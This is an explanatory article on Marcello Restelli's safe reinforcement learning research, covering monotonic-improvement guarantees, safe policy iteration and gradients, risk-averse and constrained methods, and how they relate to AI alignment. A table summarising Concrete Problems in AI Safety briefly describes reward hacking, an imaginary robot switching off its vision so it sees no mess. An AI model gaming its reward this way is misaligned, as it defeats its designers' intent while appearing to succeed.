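# Marcello Restelli's safe reinforcement learning and its relation to AI alignment

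## What "safe" means in Restelli's papers

Marcello Restelli is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. According to an announcement of his May 2026 talk by SUPSI, a Swiss university of applied sciences, he is a full professor at the Politecnico di Milano and coordinates its Real-Life Reinforcement Learning Research Lab. His applied work covers finance and energy, and his Politecnico di Milano department profile, *Restelli Marcello*, also lists robotics, autonomous vehicles and water management.

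Several of Restelli's papers present "safe" learning algorithms, meaning algorithms whose updates do not lower the program's expected reward. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, mean more than this by safety. They worry, among other things, that the reward itself may be wrong. A guarantee about reward is useful to them only if certain further claims hold, and his papers are explicit enough for a reader to identify those claims.

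Restelli has no known public statement on AI alignment or on catastrophic risk from AI, in English or in Italian. SUPSI's abstract of the 2026 talk lists "safety constraints" among practical complications such as partial observability and environments that change over time. His lab's page, Politecnico di Milano's *Our Team*, gives his research interests, prizes and editorial posts. AIRIC's *Team*, the staff page of an artificial-intelligence centre at the same university, lists him only as a co-director. He also gave an hour-long interview in Italian, Smarter Podcast's *Ep. 20 Marcello Restelli Reinforcement learning, PoliMi, ML Cube* (2021). Its published description covers his teaching, his projects with companies such as Eni, Ferrari and Pirelli, and the firm he co-founded, but doesn't mention AI risk. These sources don't show whether he is worried about the subject, so any connection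 between his work and alignment has to come from the papers.

### A program that learns on a real machine

Suppose a factory uses a program to run the pump on a water tank. Once a minute the program reads the water level (the *state*), sets the pump speed (the *action*) and receives a number (the *reward*). The level then changes, partly because of the pump and partly because the factory draws off an amount that nobody can predict exactly. The program's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick a speed at each level. A policy may involve chance, and in the algorithms discussed here it does, because a program that always picked the same speed at a given level would never try other speeds that might work better.

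A *Markov decision process* describes such a situation mathematically. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next water level depends only on the current level and pump speed, not on earlier ones.

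Say the factory pays the program +1 for each minute in which the level stays inside a target band, 0 for a minute outside it, and −50 for an overflow. The program's task is to find a policy π with a high *expected return* (the papers also call it performance), which for the tank works out as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first minute, $r_2$ the reward for the second and so on, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over the starting level, the policy's random choices and the factory's unpredictable demand. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a program that keeps the level in the band for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An overflow in the first minute adds −50 to the sum. The same overflow adds about −17 if it happens ten minutes later and −0.09 if it happens an hour later, which is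 less than the program gains from one good minute at the start. A γ much nearer 1 would suit a pump that runs all day, but later overflows still count for less with any γ below 1.

### Never worse than before

The fullest statement of the definition comes from Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*. They begin from damage. In finance the damage is usually lost money, while in robotics and driving it may be injury to people or harm to property. The authors make no assumption about what kind of damage is at stake, but they do assume that the reward encodes all of it. Goals and dangers therefore sit in a single number, as the target band and the overflow do for the tank. (Other researchers give the program a separate safety signal.)

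The safety requirement itself is *monotonic improvement*. If $\theta_k$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters after k updates, then every update must satisfy

$$J(\theta_{k+1})-J(\theta_k)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The article's displayed definition reverses these two terms by mistake, but its main theorem has them in the right order. The requirement only has to hold "with high probability", because the program estimates the effect of an update from a finite number of trial runs. It also compares average performance, so the tank may well overflow on Tuesday even if Tuesday's policy is better, in this sense, than Monday's.

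A weaker requirement is that the policy be safe once learning is over. That is reasonable when a program learns in a simulator and somebody installs the finished controller afterwards, though it is hard to make sure that safety in the simulator carries over to the machine. But sometimes nobody has a reliable simulator, and the program must learn, or at least finish learning, on the real pump. It then tries a series of mediocre policies before it finds a good one, and these can spill water on the floor. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this. Papini and colleagues point out that maximising reward would be a sufficient objective if only the final controller mattered, but most algorithms make performance rise and fall during learning, which is called *policy oscillation*.

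A common remedy is for the user to set a minimum level of performance, perhaps the average of a controller that the factory already trusts, and require the program never to fall below it. Papini and colleagues explain that this floor could also count as a floor on safety if the reward encodes danger, because low performance then goes with dangerous behaviour. Monotonic improvement is stricter, because the floor rises with every update. They concede that it is a very strong requirement, and that an algorithm that meets it will need a lot of data and learn slowly.

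### One problem out of five

This work's link to the AI safety literature is a citation of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Papini and colleagues cite it first for the general point that trial and error raises safety problems, and again for the name of the problem they address, "safe exploration", which they describe as learning while containing the damage. In a footnote, they add that they use the term only in the 2016 paper's general sense and are not asking how a program should explore efficiently. They also note that in reinforcement learning the phrase mainly refers to avoiding unsafe states. The footnote clarifies an earlier draft, *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019), which cited the 2016 paper for the term alongside two works on avoiding unsafe states, as if all three meant the same thing.

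Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents, by which they mean unintended, harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They list five problems and illustrate each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The right-hand column of the table below compares each problem with the assumptions of the 2022 paper.

| Problem | What the robot might do | In the setting of Papini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
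| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | Excluded: the reward encodes all damage |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | Excluded for the same reason |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out somebody's belongings because it cannot keep asking whose they are | Excluded: an informative reward is always available |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop | The subject of the paper |
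| Distributional shift | Carry habits from the office on to a factory floor | Excluded: the decision process stays fixed |

So the citation covers one of the five problems, and the paper's assumptions exclude the other four. Restelli and his co-authors use the source fairly, because the problem they took from it already presupposed a correct reward. Amodei and colleagues sort their problems by what went wrong. They put safe exploration among the cases where the designer has written down the correct objective but the system learns from too little data or with too weak a model. Side effects and reward hacking belong to the cases where the objective is wrong, so maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

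Outside its discussion of safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to Restelli's idea in one place. As one remedy for side effects, it suggests starting from a policy that is known to be safe but not very good, and improving from there. This resembles monotonic improvement from a trusted controller, but "safe" here means that the policy disturbs little around it, and the paper proposes using that policy as a baseline for measuring disturbance. If the pump's reward leaves out the noise in the workshop next door, each new policy can have a higher J and still be louder than the last.

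### From a safe start to safe successors

Papini and colleagues conclude from monotonic improvement that "if the initial policy is safe, so will be all the subsequent ones." This inference has four premises.

1. The first policy is safe.
2. The reward records every harm that matters.
3. A policy with no lower expected return is no less safe.
4. No update lowers expected return.

So every later policy is safe.

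The authors state a safe starting policy as a condition. They have in mind a factory that already has a reliable controller and wants to replace it with one that learns. Their experiments do not begin that way. In one of them, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the first policy chooses its pushes uniformly at random. This is harmless in simulation, but it means the experiment tests whether performance falls and doesn't show how to obtain a safe first policy.

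They also explicitly assume that the reward is complete. The 2019 draft puts this a little more strongly at one point, referring to a reward that "completely encodes danger" where the published article says that the reward "also encodes danger". The change is probably one of style, since both versions say elsewhere that the damage is entirely in the reward.

Expected return can rise while harm becomes more frequent, even when the reward includes a penalty for every harm. Papini and colleagues therefore can't go directly, as they do, from the completeness of the reward to the claim that return tracks safety. In the tank example, suppose the trusted controller never overflows but keeps the level in the band only half the time, so that its J is 5. A new policy keeps the level in the band all the time, except that in one start out of twenty it overflows in the first minute. Its J is about 7.5,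 which is higher than the trusted controller's even though the reward applies the agreed penalty to every overflow and the new policy overflows more often.

As a partial answer, the authors suggest that in a safety-critical application one could choose the reward so that any policy performing better than the trusted controller is always safe. For the tank, this works up to a point. If the penalty for an overflow were 5,000 instead of 50, no policy with a J of at least 5 could overflow in the first minute more than about once in a thousand starts. A large enough penalty can therefore make the premise true if "safe" means "below some small probability of overflow". It cannot reduce that probability to zero, because the paper requires bounded rewards, and with any finite penalty, better service can offset some rate of overflow. Discounting also weakens the penalty. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of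 5,000 shrinks to about 9 after an hour, so a policy could overflow at that point in more than half of all runs and still match the old controller's J of 5. Whoever sets the penalty has to allow for all this in advance. The authors seem aware that expected return is not the only possible measure of safety, since they name risk-averse learning and learning under constraints as other concepts of safety to which their guarantees might extend.

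The remaining premise is that no update lowers expected return. The paper proves this for cases with a known bound on the size of the reward, a class of policies whose performance changes smoothly with their parameters, and enough trial runs before each update. Even then, the guarantee can fail with a probability that the user chooses. The inference would also hold under the weaker premise that no later policy performs worse than the first one, and Papini and colleagues describe a variant of their algorithm that guarantees only this.

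## Updates that do not lower expected reward

Policy iteration, which Howard published in 1960, never makes a policy worse as long as the program has a perfect model of its task. The method alternates between two steps. In the evaluation step, the program uses the model to compute the exact value of each action in each state, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the current policy afterwards. In the improvement step, it switches to the highest-valued action in every state, which produces the *greedy* policy. After finitely many rounds, the program reaches the best policy.

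A program controlling a real pump can only estimate the value of each speed. Suppose that at a certain water level fast pumping is worth 7.02 and slow pumping 7.00, and that the estimates may be off by 0.05. The program may then rank slow pumping higher. If it does, the greedy step makes it switch entirely to slow pumping at that level, even though the error is small. Similar mistakes at other levels add up, and they also change which levels the tank reaches. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021), which Restelli co-wrote, follows earlier work in tracing policy oscillation mainly to this abrupt switch. It reports that performance typically improves fast in the first rounds and then gets stuck or oscillates.

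Repeated updates can fail to find the best policy even in a very small problem. Koller and Parr (2000), whose example Metelli and colleagues reuse, put four states in a row and rewarded the program for being in either of the middle two. The best policy is to head for the middle. But if the program approximates the values with a quadratic curve and starts from "always go right", it alternates between two policies, neither of which is the best.

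### Mixing the old policy with a new one

Kakade and Langford proposed a remedy in 2002, *conservative policy iteration*. Instead of jumping to the greedy policy, the program mixes a little of it into the old one:

$$\pi'=\alpha\,\bar\pi+(1-\alpha)\,\pi$$

Here π is the old policy, $\bar\pi$ is a target policy (usually the greedy one) and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the program follows the target policy in a random tenth of its decisions and the old policy in the rest.

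To choose α, the program needs to predict how the mixture will perform. Kakade and Langford proved that the difference in expected return between two policies equals the new policy's advantage over the old one, averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits and divided by 1 − γ. The program doesn't know those states until it has run the new policy. It does know which states the old policy visits, and similar policies visit similar states. So it can average over the old policy's states and subtract a penalty for the mismatch. For a mixture, Metelli and colleagues arrive at

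$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha A}{1-\gamma}\;-\;\frac{\alpha^2\,\gamma\, D\, S}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- A is the target's expected advantage over the old policy, averaged over the states that the old policy visits.
- D is the distance between the target and the old policy: the absolute differences between their action probabilities, summed in each state and averaged in the same way. It lies between 0 and 2.
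- S is the span of the advantage, meaning the gap between the states where the target's advantage is highest and lowest.

The gain grows with α but the penalty grows with α², so whenever A is positive some small enough step has a guaranteed improvement. The step with the largest guarantee is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,A}{\gamma\, D\, S},\qquad\text{with a guaranteed gain of}\quad \frac{A^2}{2\gamma\, D\, S}.$$

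(If α\* comes out above 1, the program simply adopts the target.)

Take γ = 0.9, A = 0.1, D = 0.5 and S = 1, with rewards between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than 10. Then α\* is about 0.022 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.011. The program follows the target in one decision out of 45. A full jump to the target would have a predicted gain of 1 and a penalty of 22.5, so the bound would not guarantee any improvement. The jump might still be a good choice, and it always is when the values are exact and the target is greedy, so the penalty can be very pessimistic.

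Conservative policy iteration is more pessimistic still. It assumes the worst about both the distance and the span, which amounts to replacing D × S, here 0.5, with its largest possible value, 40. In the form that Metelli and colleagues give, the 2002 rule produces a step of about 0.00028 and a guaranteed gain of about 0.00014, both eighty times smaller. (Kakade and Langford's own version also rounds a factor of γ up to 1, which lowers both figures by another tenth.)

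In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2013), Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues introduced choosing each new policy by maximising a tighter lower bound, and stopping when no policy has a guaranteed improvement. One of their two algorithms uses a single α for all states. The other uses a separate α for each state, so the program can change its behaviour a lot at one water level and not at all at another. The 2021 article of the same name tightened the bound to the form above and added an algorithm with a separate α for every state and action.

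Metelli and colleagues first compared the methods on a chain of 50 states with exact values. Ordinary policy iteration found the best policy in one round. The single-α algorithm took 44 rounds and the two others took more than 100, while conservative policy iteration approaches the best policy but never reaches it. Caution slowed learning and brought no benefit in this experiment, as the researchers acknowledge. They designed the methods for programs whose estimates aren't fully reliable.

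### The cost of estimation

When the program has to estimate A from trial runs, it can also misjudge whether a step is safe. Metelli and colleagues therefore subtract the largest likely error from the estimate before computing the step. They also use a cruder bound, because estimating the span accurately would take too much data.

In the example above, assume that the estimated advantage is 0.1 with an error of at most 0.05, that a 10% chance of a larger error is acceptable, and that the distance is 0.5 in every state. By their formulas, the program then needs about 213,000 trial runs of 74 steps each to make one update, with a step size of 1/450 and a guaranteed gain of about 0.0006. On a pump that acts once a minute, those runs would take about 30 years, not counting the runs needed to choose a target policy.

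These figures come from worst-case formulas. A program could often work with far fewer runs, but the proof would then no longer apply. The paper's tests with these theoretical sample sizes use a chain of four states and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.65, and a higher discount factor would require even more data. Starting from exactly the wrong policy, both safe algorithms in these tests needed fewer rounds than conservative policy iteration. The version with a separate α for each state was the fastest, the reverse of the result with exact values.

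### Safe Policy Gradient

All of this assumes a table with one entry for every state and action, which a robot arm with continuous joint angles doesn't have. Its designers usually write the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ, and the program moves θ along an estimate of the *gradient*, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Papini and colleagues' Safe Policy Gradient algorithm extends the guarantee to policies of this kind.

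The policy distance now gives way to a *smoothness constant*, L, which limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. If a step changes the parameters by Δ, then

$$J(\theta+\Delta)-J(\theta)\ \ge\ \langle\Delta,\nabla J(\theta)\rangle-\frac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

Once again there is a predicted gain minus a penalty that grows with the square of the step. The algorithm works as follows.

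1. Before learning starts, the program computes L from the largest possible reward, the discount factor and the type of policy.
2. It runs the current policy and, after each run, updates its estimate of the gradient and a bound on the estimate's error.
3. It stops collecting runs once the error bound is no more than half the length of the estimated gradient.
4. It moves the parameters by 1/(2L) times the estimated gradient, discards the data and begins again.

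With an exact gradient, the best step size would be 1/L. Papini and colleagues use 1/(2L) because the gradient must be estimated from sampled runs, and this step size gives the largest guaranteed gain per run. Each update then improves expected return by at least the squared length of the estimated gradient divided by 8L, unless the error bound fails.

The user sets the total probability of such a failure, δ, and the program gives update number k a share of δ/(k(k+1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, however long learning goes on. With δ = 0.05, the first update may fail with probability 0.025, the second with about 0.008 and the third with about 0.004. The program divides each share again among its successive checks of the stopping rule, because each check is another chance of error. As the policy approaches an optimum, the gradient shrinks, so the program needs more runs to measure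 it.

Papini and colleagues (2022) describe their theorem as the first rigorous guarantee for updates that follow an estimated gradient. A 2013 paper on step sizes by Pirotta and co-authors stated its bound in terms of the estimate, but the bound applied to an update that used the exact gradient. Papini and colleagues call this gap easy to overlook.

L is proportional to the largest possible reward or penalty. In the water tank example, raising the overflow penalty from 50 to 5,000 helps to make expected return a better measure of safety, but it also makes L a hundred times larger and the step size a hundred times smaller. The error bound in the basic algorithm also grows a hundredfold. If overflows are already so rare that the gradient hardly changes, the program needs about ten thousand times as many runs per update to keep its guarantee about reward.

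### What the experiments test

Papini and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. One was a linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the program must hold a quantity near zero with little effort. They used a single variable, trial runs of ten steps and a policy that adds random noise to its actions. L was about 200 and the overall failure probability was 0.05. They could calculate the true expected return of every policy for this task, so random variation between runs could not hide a decline or create the appearance of one. Performance rose steadily in all five repetitions. It also rose steadily under AdaBatch, an older algorithm of Papini's, but more slowly, because the new algorithm's steps were usually more than a hundred times larger. A variant with step size 1/L reached a good policy sooner, but the original did better in the long run.

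Five learning runs are too few to verify a failure rate of 5%. An algorithm that failed in 20% of runs would still complete five without a failure about a third of the time. Support for the guarantee comes from the proof, and the experiment mainly shows that the algorithm can learn at a tolerable speed on a tiny problem.

The results for the cart-pole task, in which the program balances a pole, are harder to interpret. The program earns a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, up to 100 steps. Here the authors allowed a failure probability of 0.2, the larger step size of 1/L and a weaker safety requirement. They also ran a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which has no safety guarantee, with the same step size and a fixed 100 runs per update. It too learned without significant oscillation. The authors take this as a sign that their settings were still too conservative, which seems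 right. Because updates this small were apparently harmless even without the rule for collecting data, the experiment can't show any benefit from that rule.

### Weaker requirements

The weaker requirement on cart-pole is one of two that Papini and colleagues formulate. The *baseline constraint* is a fixed floor on performance, set at λ times the return of a trusted controller. Under a *milestone constraint*, every new policy must earn at least λ times the best return so far:

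$$J(\theta_{k+1})\ \ge\ \lambda\,\max_{j\le k}J(\theta_j).$$

The user picks λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 restores monotonic improvement, and lower values let the program use noisier gradient estimates and learn from fewer runs. Because the program's true performance is unknown, it uses a cautiously low estimate of the current return and a cautiously high estimate of the best one.

The article uses λ inconsistently. The cart-pole experiment used values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the equation, λ = 0.1 allows performance to fall to 10% of its best level, but the discussion of the results gives the threshold for λ = 0.1 as 90% of the best level, as if λ were the permitted drop. The appendix that analyses the algorithm is consistent with the equation, as is the remark that λ = 0 corresponds to the algorithm without guarantees. The 90% is therefore probably a slip in the text, although the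 plotted threshold might also be 90%. The claim that performance never fell below the threshold is a respectable result if the threshold was 90%, but a very weak one if it was 10%.

A low λ is not enough to infer that a safe starting policy will have safe successors. Suppose the trusted pump controller has a return of 5 and λ is 0.4. The milestone constraint then permits a first update to a policy with a return of 2. It would protect the original return of 5 only after some policy had reached 12.5, which is impossible because the tank's maximum is 10. A baseline constraint with λ = 1 protects the original return but still allows the program to lose some of its later gains.

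### Limits that the authors concede

Papini and colleagues call their contribution "mostly theoretical". The constants in their formulas describe the worst case and can be very large, which in most problems of interest would make the algorithm too cautious. Learning is slow "even in small problems".

They have also worked out the constants for only two simple families of policies that use hand-chosen features. Most current applications use deep neural networks, which learn their own features. To extend the proof to these networks, the authors would need limits on how sharply a network's output can respond to changes in its weights, and they suggest that smooth activation functions might help. They call deep policies the most important extension but leave it for later work.

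Caution may also keep the algorithm from exploring. If every policy between the current one and a much better one performs worse than the current one, an algorithm that avoids every decline may never reach the better policy. The authors warn that this could make some tasks very hard to learn. A factory would then have a pump controller that is no worse than the old one but never becomes much better.

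### TRPO, PPO and learning without a table

The same line of theory led to two widely used algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO; Schulman and colleagues, 2015) and proximal policy optimization (PPO; 2017). Their updates also stay close to the current policy, and related penalties for policy change appear in language model training. Restelli has co-written a trust-region method for a risk-averse objective.

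TRPO's theory measures the change between two policies by their *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the version that Papini and colleagues derive for their setting, the penalty is 2γR/(1−γ)³ times the largest divergence in any state, where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a divergence of only 0.01 in a single state gives a penalty of 18, when returns lie between −10 and 10. The program also can't calculate this bound exactly for a gradient update, so TRPO relies on approximations that work very well in practice but that the proof doesn't cover. Papini and colleagues say this is not a criticism of TRPO, only a reason not to treat it as an algorithm with guaranteed monotonic improvement.

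*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection. TRPO and PPO descend from conservative policy iteration, whose guarantees require accurate values for practically every state and action. Programs with large state spaces instead use *function approximation*, which means fitting a formula or a network that gives roughly the right values. The guarantees then often fail, even with unlimited data, because the formula or network may be unable to represent the true values.

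Their solution is to give up accurate estimates for ones that are certainly not too high. The program allows a set of values only if each estimate is no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Repeating this one-step calculation then never lowers the estimates, and it converges to the true values, so the original estimates must be at or below them. The program also requires that no estimate fall from one round to the next, and among the sets that meet both conditions, it picks the one farthest above the previous estimates. The conservative version of the algorithm then mixes the old policy with the greedy one, using a step that generalises the α\* of Metelli and colleagues.

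This guarantee differs from monotonic improvement. The new policy's return may be lower than the old policy's, but it can't fall below the certified estimate, which never goes down. Eshwar and colleagues say they would have preferred a guarantee relative to the old policy's true return. Their version could still be enough for safety, because if engineers can certify at the start that the trusted controller earns at least some safe level, every later policy will earn at least that much. The theory assumes that the program can do the one-step calculation exactly, which requires a correct model of the task.

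In simulated inventory control, with 50 stock levels and 100 repetitions, the non-conservative version of the new algorithm had the best average final performance, ahead of conservative and safe policy iteration. The conservative version was competitive but varied more between repetitions. Eshwar and colleagues also built a deep-learning variant for simulated robots, which matched or outperformed a standard algorithm on five tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply to this variant, because it replaces the strict test with a penalty in training, and its value estimates were mostly, but not always, below the actual returns. The exact algorithm can stop improving when the chosen family of formulas contains no better estimate that passes the test. Eshwar and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since the algorithm avoids harmful updates by leaving the policy unchanged.

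## Risk aversion, constraints and safe exploration

Expected return can rise while harm becomes more frequent, as with the overflowing tank. Researchers have several ways to guard against this, which are easier to compare using a simpler example. Suppose each episode consists of a single decision. Policy A always earns 10. Policy B earns 12 in 99% of episodes and causes an accident in the other 1%, with a reward of −100. B's expected return is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88, which is higher than A's, so monotonic improvement allows a switch from A to B.

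Other criteria would prevent the switch from A to B. One is to maximise the mean reward minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how strongly the program avoids risk. B's variance is about 124, so B scores 10.88 − 124λ against A's 10, and the program stays with A once λ exceeds about 0.007. Another is to cap the probability of an accident at 0.5%, which rules out B whatever its mean reward.

Papini and colleagues suggest redesigning the reward so that only safe policies can beat the trusted one, which can also work here. If the reward for an accident is −388 instead of −100, a policy with accident probability p earns at most 12 − 400p, so it can match A's 10 only if p is 0.5% or less. The limit tightens as the program improves. Once it earns 11, monotonic improvement excludes any policy with an accident probability above 0.25%.

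But the designer has to know in advance what the trusted policy earns, what accident rate is tolerable, and the most any policy could earn without an accident. The last is the hardest to know, because people use learning programs partly to find strategies that nobody has thought of. If one of those strategies earns 20 in a good episode, it can cause an accident in nearly 2.5% of episodes and still match A.

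### Reward volatility

Restelli and his co-authors changed the objective itself in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2020). Earlier risk-averse methods usually penalised the variance of the total reward over a run, as *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Bisi and colleagues penalise the variance of single-step rewards, because an investment bank, for instance, has to watch the risk of its positions every day. They call this quantity *reward volatility*:

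$$\nu^2(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-\bar J)^2\big],\qquad \bar J=(1-\gamma)\,J(\pi).$$

Here r is the reward for one step and $\bar J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps weighted less. The expectation uses the same weights. The program maximises $\bar J-\lambda\nu^2$, which appears in the paper as J − λν² because J there already denotes this average.

For the water tank, the trusted controller that keeps the level in the band half the time has an average reward of 0.5 and a volatility of 0.25. The policy that overflows in the first minute of one start in twenty has a higher average, about 0.75, but its volatility is about 13. The trusted controller therefore scores higher for any λ above about 0.02. An overflow an hour into the run would add far less to the volatility, because discounting shrinks its contribution here too.

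The 2019 preprint of the paper uses a small deterministic decision process to show how volatility differs from the variance of the return. Two policies with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 illustrate the same difference. The first earns 1 at every step, and the second alternates between 1.9 and 0, starting with 1.9. Both always have a return of 10, so the variance of the return is zero. The volatility is 0 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, so a program that avoids volatility picks the first.

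Low volatility does guarantee a low variance of the return:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{return})\ \le\ \frac{\nu^2(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The return is a weighted average of the individual rewards multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. With γ = 0.9, this bounds the variance of the return at 100 times the volatility. The variance reaches this bound if chance at the first step determines all later rewards. If every reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the variance is only about 5.3 times the volatility.

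The penalty at each step depends on the average reward, which changes with the policy. Bisi and colleagues' *trust region volatility optimization* (TRVO) uses r − λ(r − $\bar J$)² as the reward and keeps $\bar J$ at the old policy's value during an update. This never overstates the new policy's score, because mean squared deviation is smallest around the average. TRVO can then use the same kind of bound as for ordinary reward, a predicted gain minus a penalty for changing the policy. In theory, no update lowers $\bar J-\lambda\nu^2$. The practical algorithm adapts TRPO and uses the same approximations.

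The paper distinguishes safety in behaviour from safety in updating. The volatility term addresses the risk that a policy's rewards vary a lot, and the trust region addresses the risk that the next policy is worse than the current one. With λ = 0.01, a program that starts from policy A will not move to B, but one that starts from B may move to A even though this lowers its expected return.

Bisi and colleagues tested the method in two simulated financial settings, managing a portfolio and trading the S&P 500 share index. They published the results as plots, without figures for how much return was lost with each reduction in volatility. In *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Vittori and Restelli (2020) later used TRVO to hedge options, which means trading to offset changes in an option's value. They trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion. The resulting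 strategy outperformed the standard Black–Scholes hedge and also worked on options and market behaviour that differed from those in training.

These are natural uses for variance, since a trader dislikes fluctuation itself, but variance is a poorer measure of danger. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that it can understate rare but severe events and that it penalises unexpected gains as much as losses. For example, if policy C earns 0 or 20 with equal probability, its mean is 10 and its variance is 100. If policy D earns 11 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and −20 in the other, its mean is about 10.97 and its variance is about 1. A mean-variance objective ranks D above C whatever the value of λ, although only D ever makes a loss.

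Variance remains a popular measure of risk because it is easy to interpret and compute, but Restelli has also supervised work on alternatives. Bonetti's thesis, *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proposed two objectives that use single-step rewards and are *coherent*. Coherence is a set of conditions which implies, among other things, that an option cannot count as riskier than another if it is never worse. Bonetti takes risk into account to limit "the chance of rare but dangerous events".

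### A separate limit on harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a cost of its own. At each step the program receives a reward and one or more costs, and the designer sets a limit $b_i$ for each cost. If $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of cost i under policy π, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

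In the example with A and B, suppose an accident has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.005. B exceeds the limit and A is well below it. The best policy picks each half the time, which gives an accident rate of exactly 0.5% and an expected return of 10.44. This is why the best policy in a constrained problem is usually random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic.

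To enforce the limit, most algorithms use a *Lagrange multiplier* μ, which sets how much weight cost has relative to reward. The algorithm improves its policy on J(π) − μ(C(π) − b), then raises μ if the cost is over the limit b and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under. The designer chooses a tolerable amount of harm and doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, as they would with a fixed penalty in the reward.

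Dai, Pan and colleagues applied this scheme to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward while limiting the expected cost, using a multiplier that adjusted during training to enforce the limit. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful replies in their evaluation fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

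Dai and colleagues would ideally have required every reply to be harmless, but that is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited average harmfulness instead. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that very cautious replies to some prompts can then offset harmful replies to others. Their method prevents this by penalising violations on each prompt separately. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train the model using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its harmfulness, then run a statistical test of whether the finished model meets the limit.

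Averages pose the same problem for robots and pumps. Montenegro, Papini, Mussi and Metelli (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that expected cost may not reliably indicate safe behaviour, and they also allow limits on measures of risk, such as *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst 5% of episodes, policy A still averages 10, while B averages −10.4.

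### Guarantees for the final policy

The multiplier can also make a program alternate between policies. In the example, A and B are equally good when the multiplier is 88, because 1% of 88 is 0.88, the amount by which B's return is higher. When the multiplier is lower, the program chooses B and exceeds the accident limit. It then raises the multiplier past 88 and switches to A, which lets the multiplier fall until the program returns to B. The accident rate may average 0.5% over all of training, though neither policy has that rate.

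Many of the standard guarantees cover only such an average. They apply to a *mixture policy*, where the program stores every policy it has gone through and picks one at random each time it runs. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a policy picked this way may significantly violate the constraints. In practice, engineers install the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Researchers have therefore recently tried to prove *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy comes close to the best possible return and to meeting the constraints.

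The 2024 paper by Montenegro and three colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano is one such result. Restelli did not co-write it, but two of the colleagues, Papini and Metelli, wrote the safe-update papers with him. The algorithm subtracts a small penalty for large multipliers, which damps the swings but shifts the solution slightly. The proof covers several constraints at once and continuous states and actions. It assumes *gradient domination*, roughly that a policy with a small gradient is close to the best one, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a bad policy.

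*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to programs that learn with random actions but switch the randomness off when training ends. Engineers often want it off for reliability and traceability.

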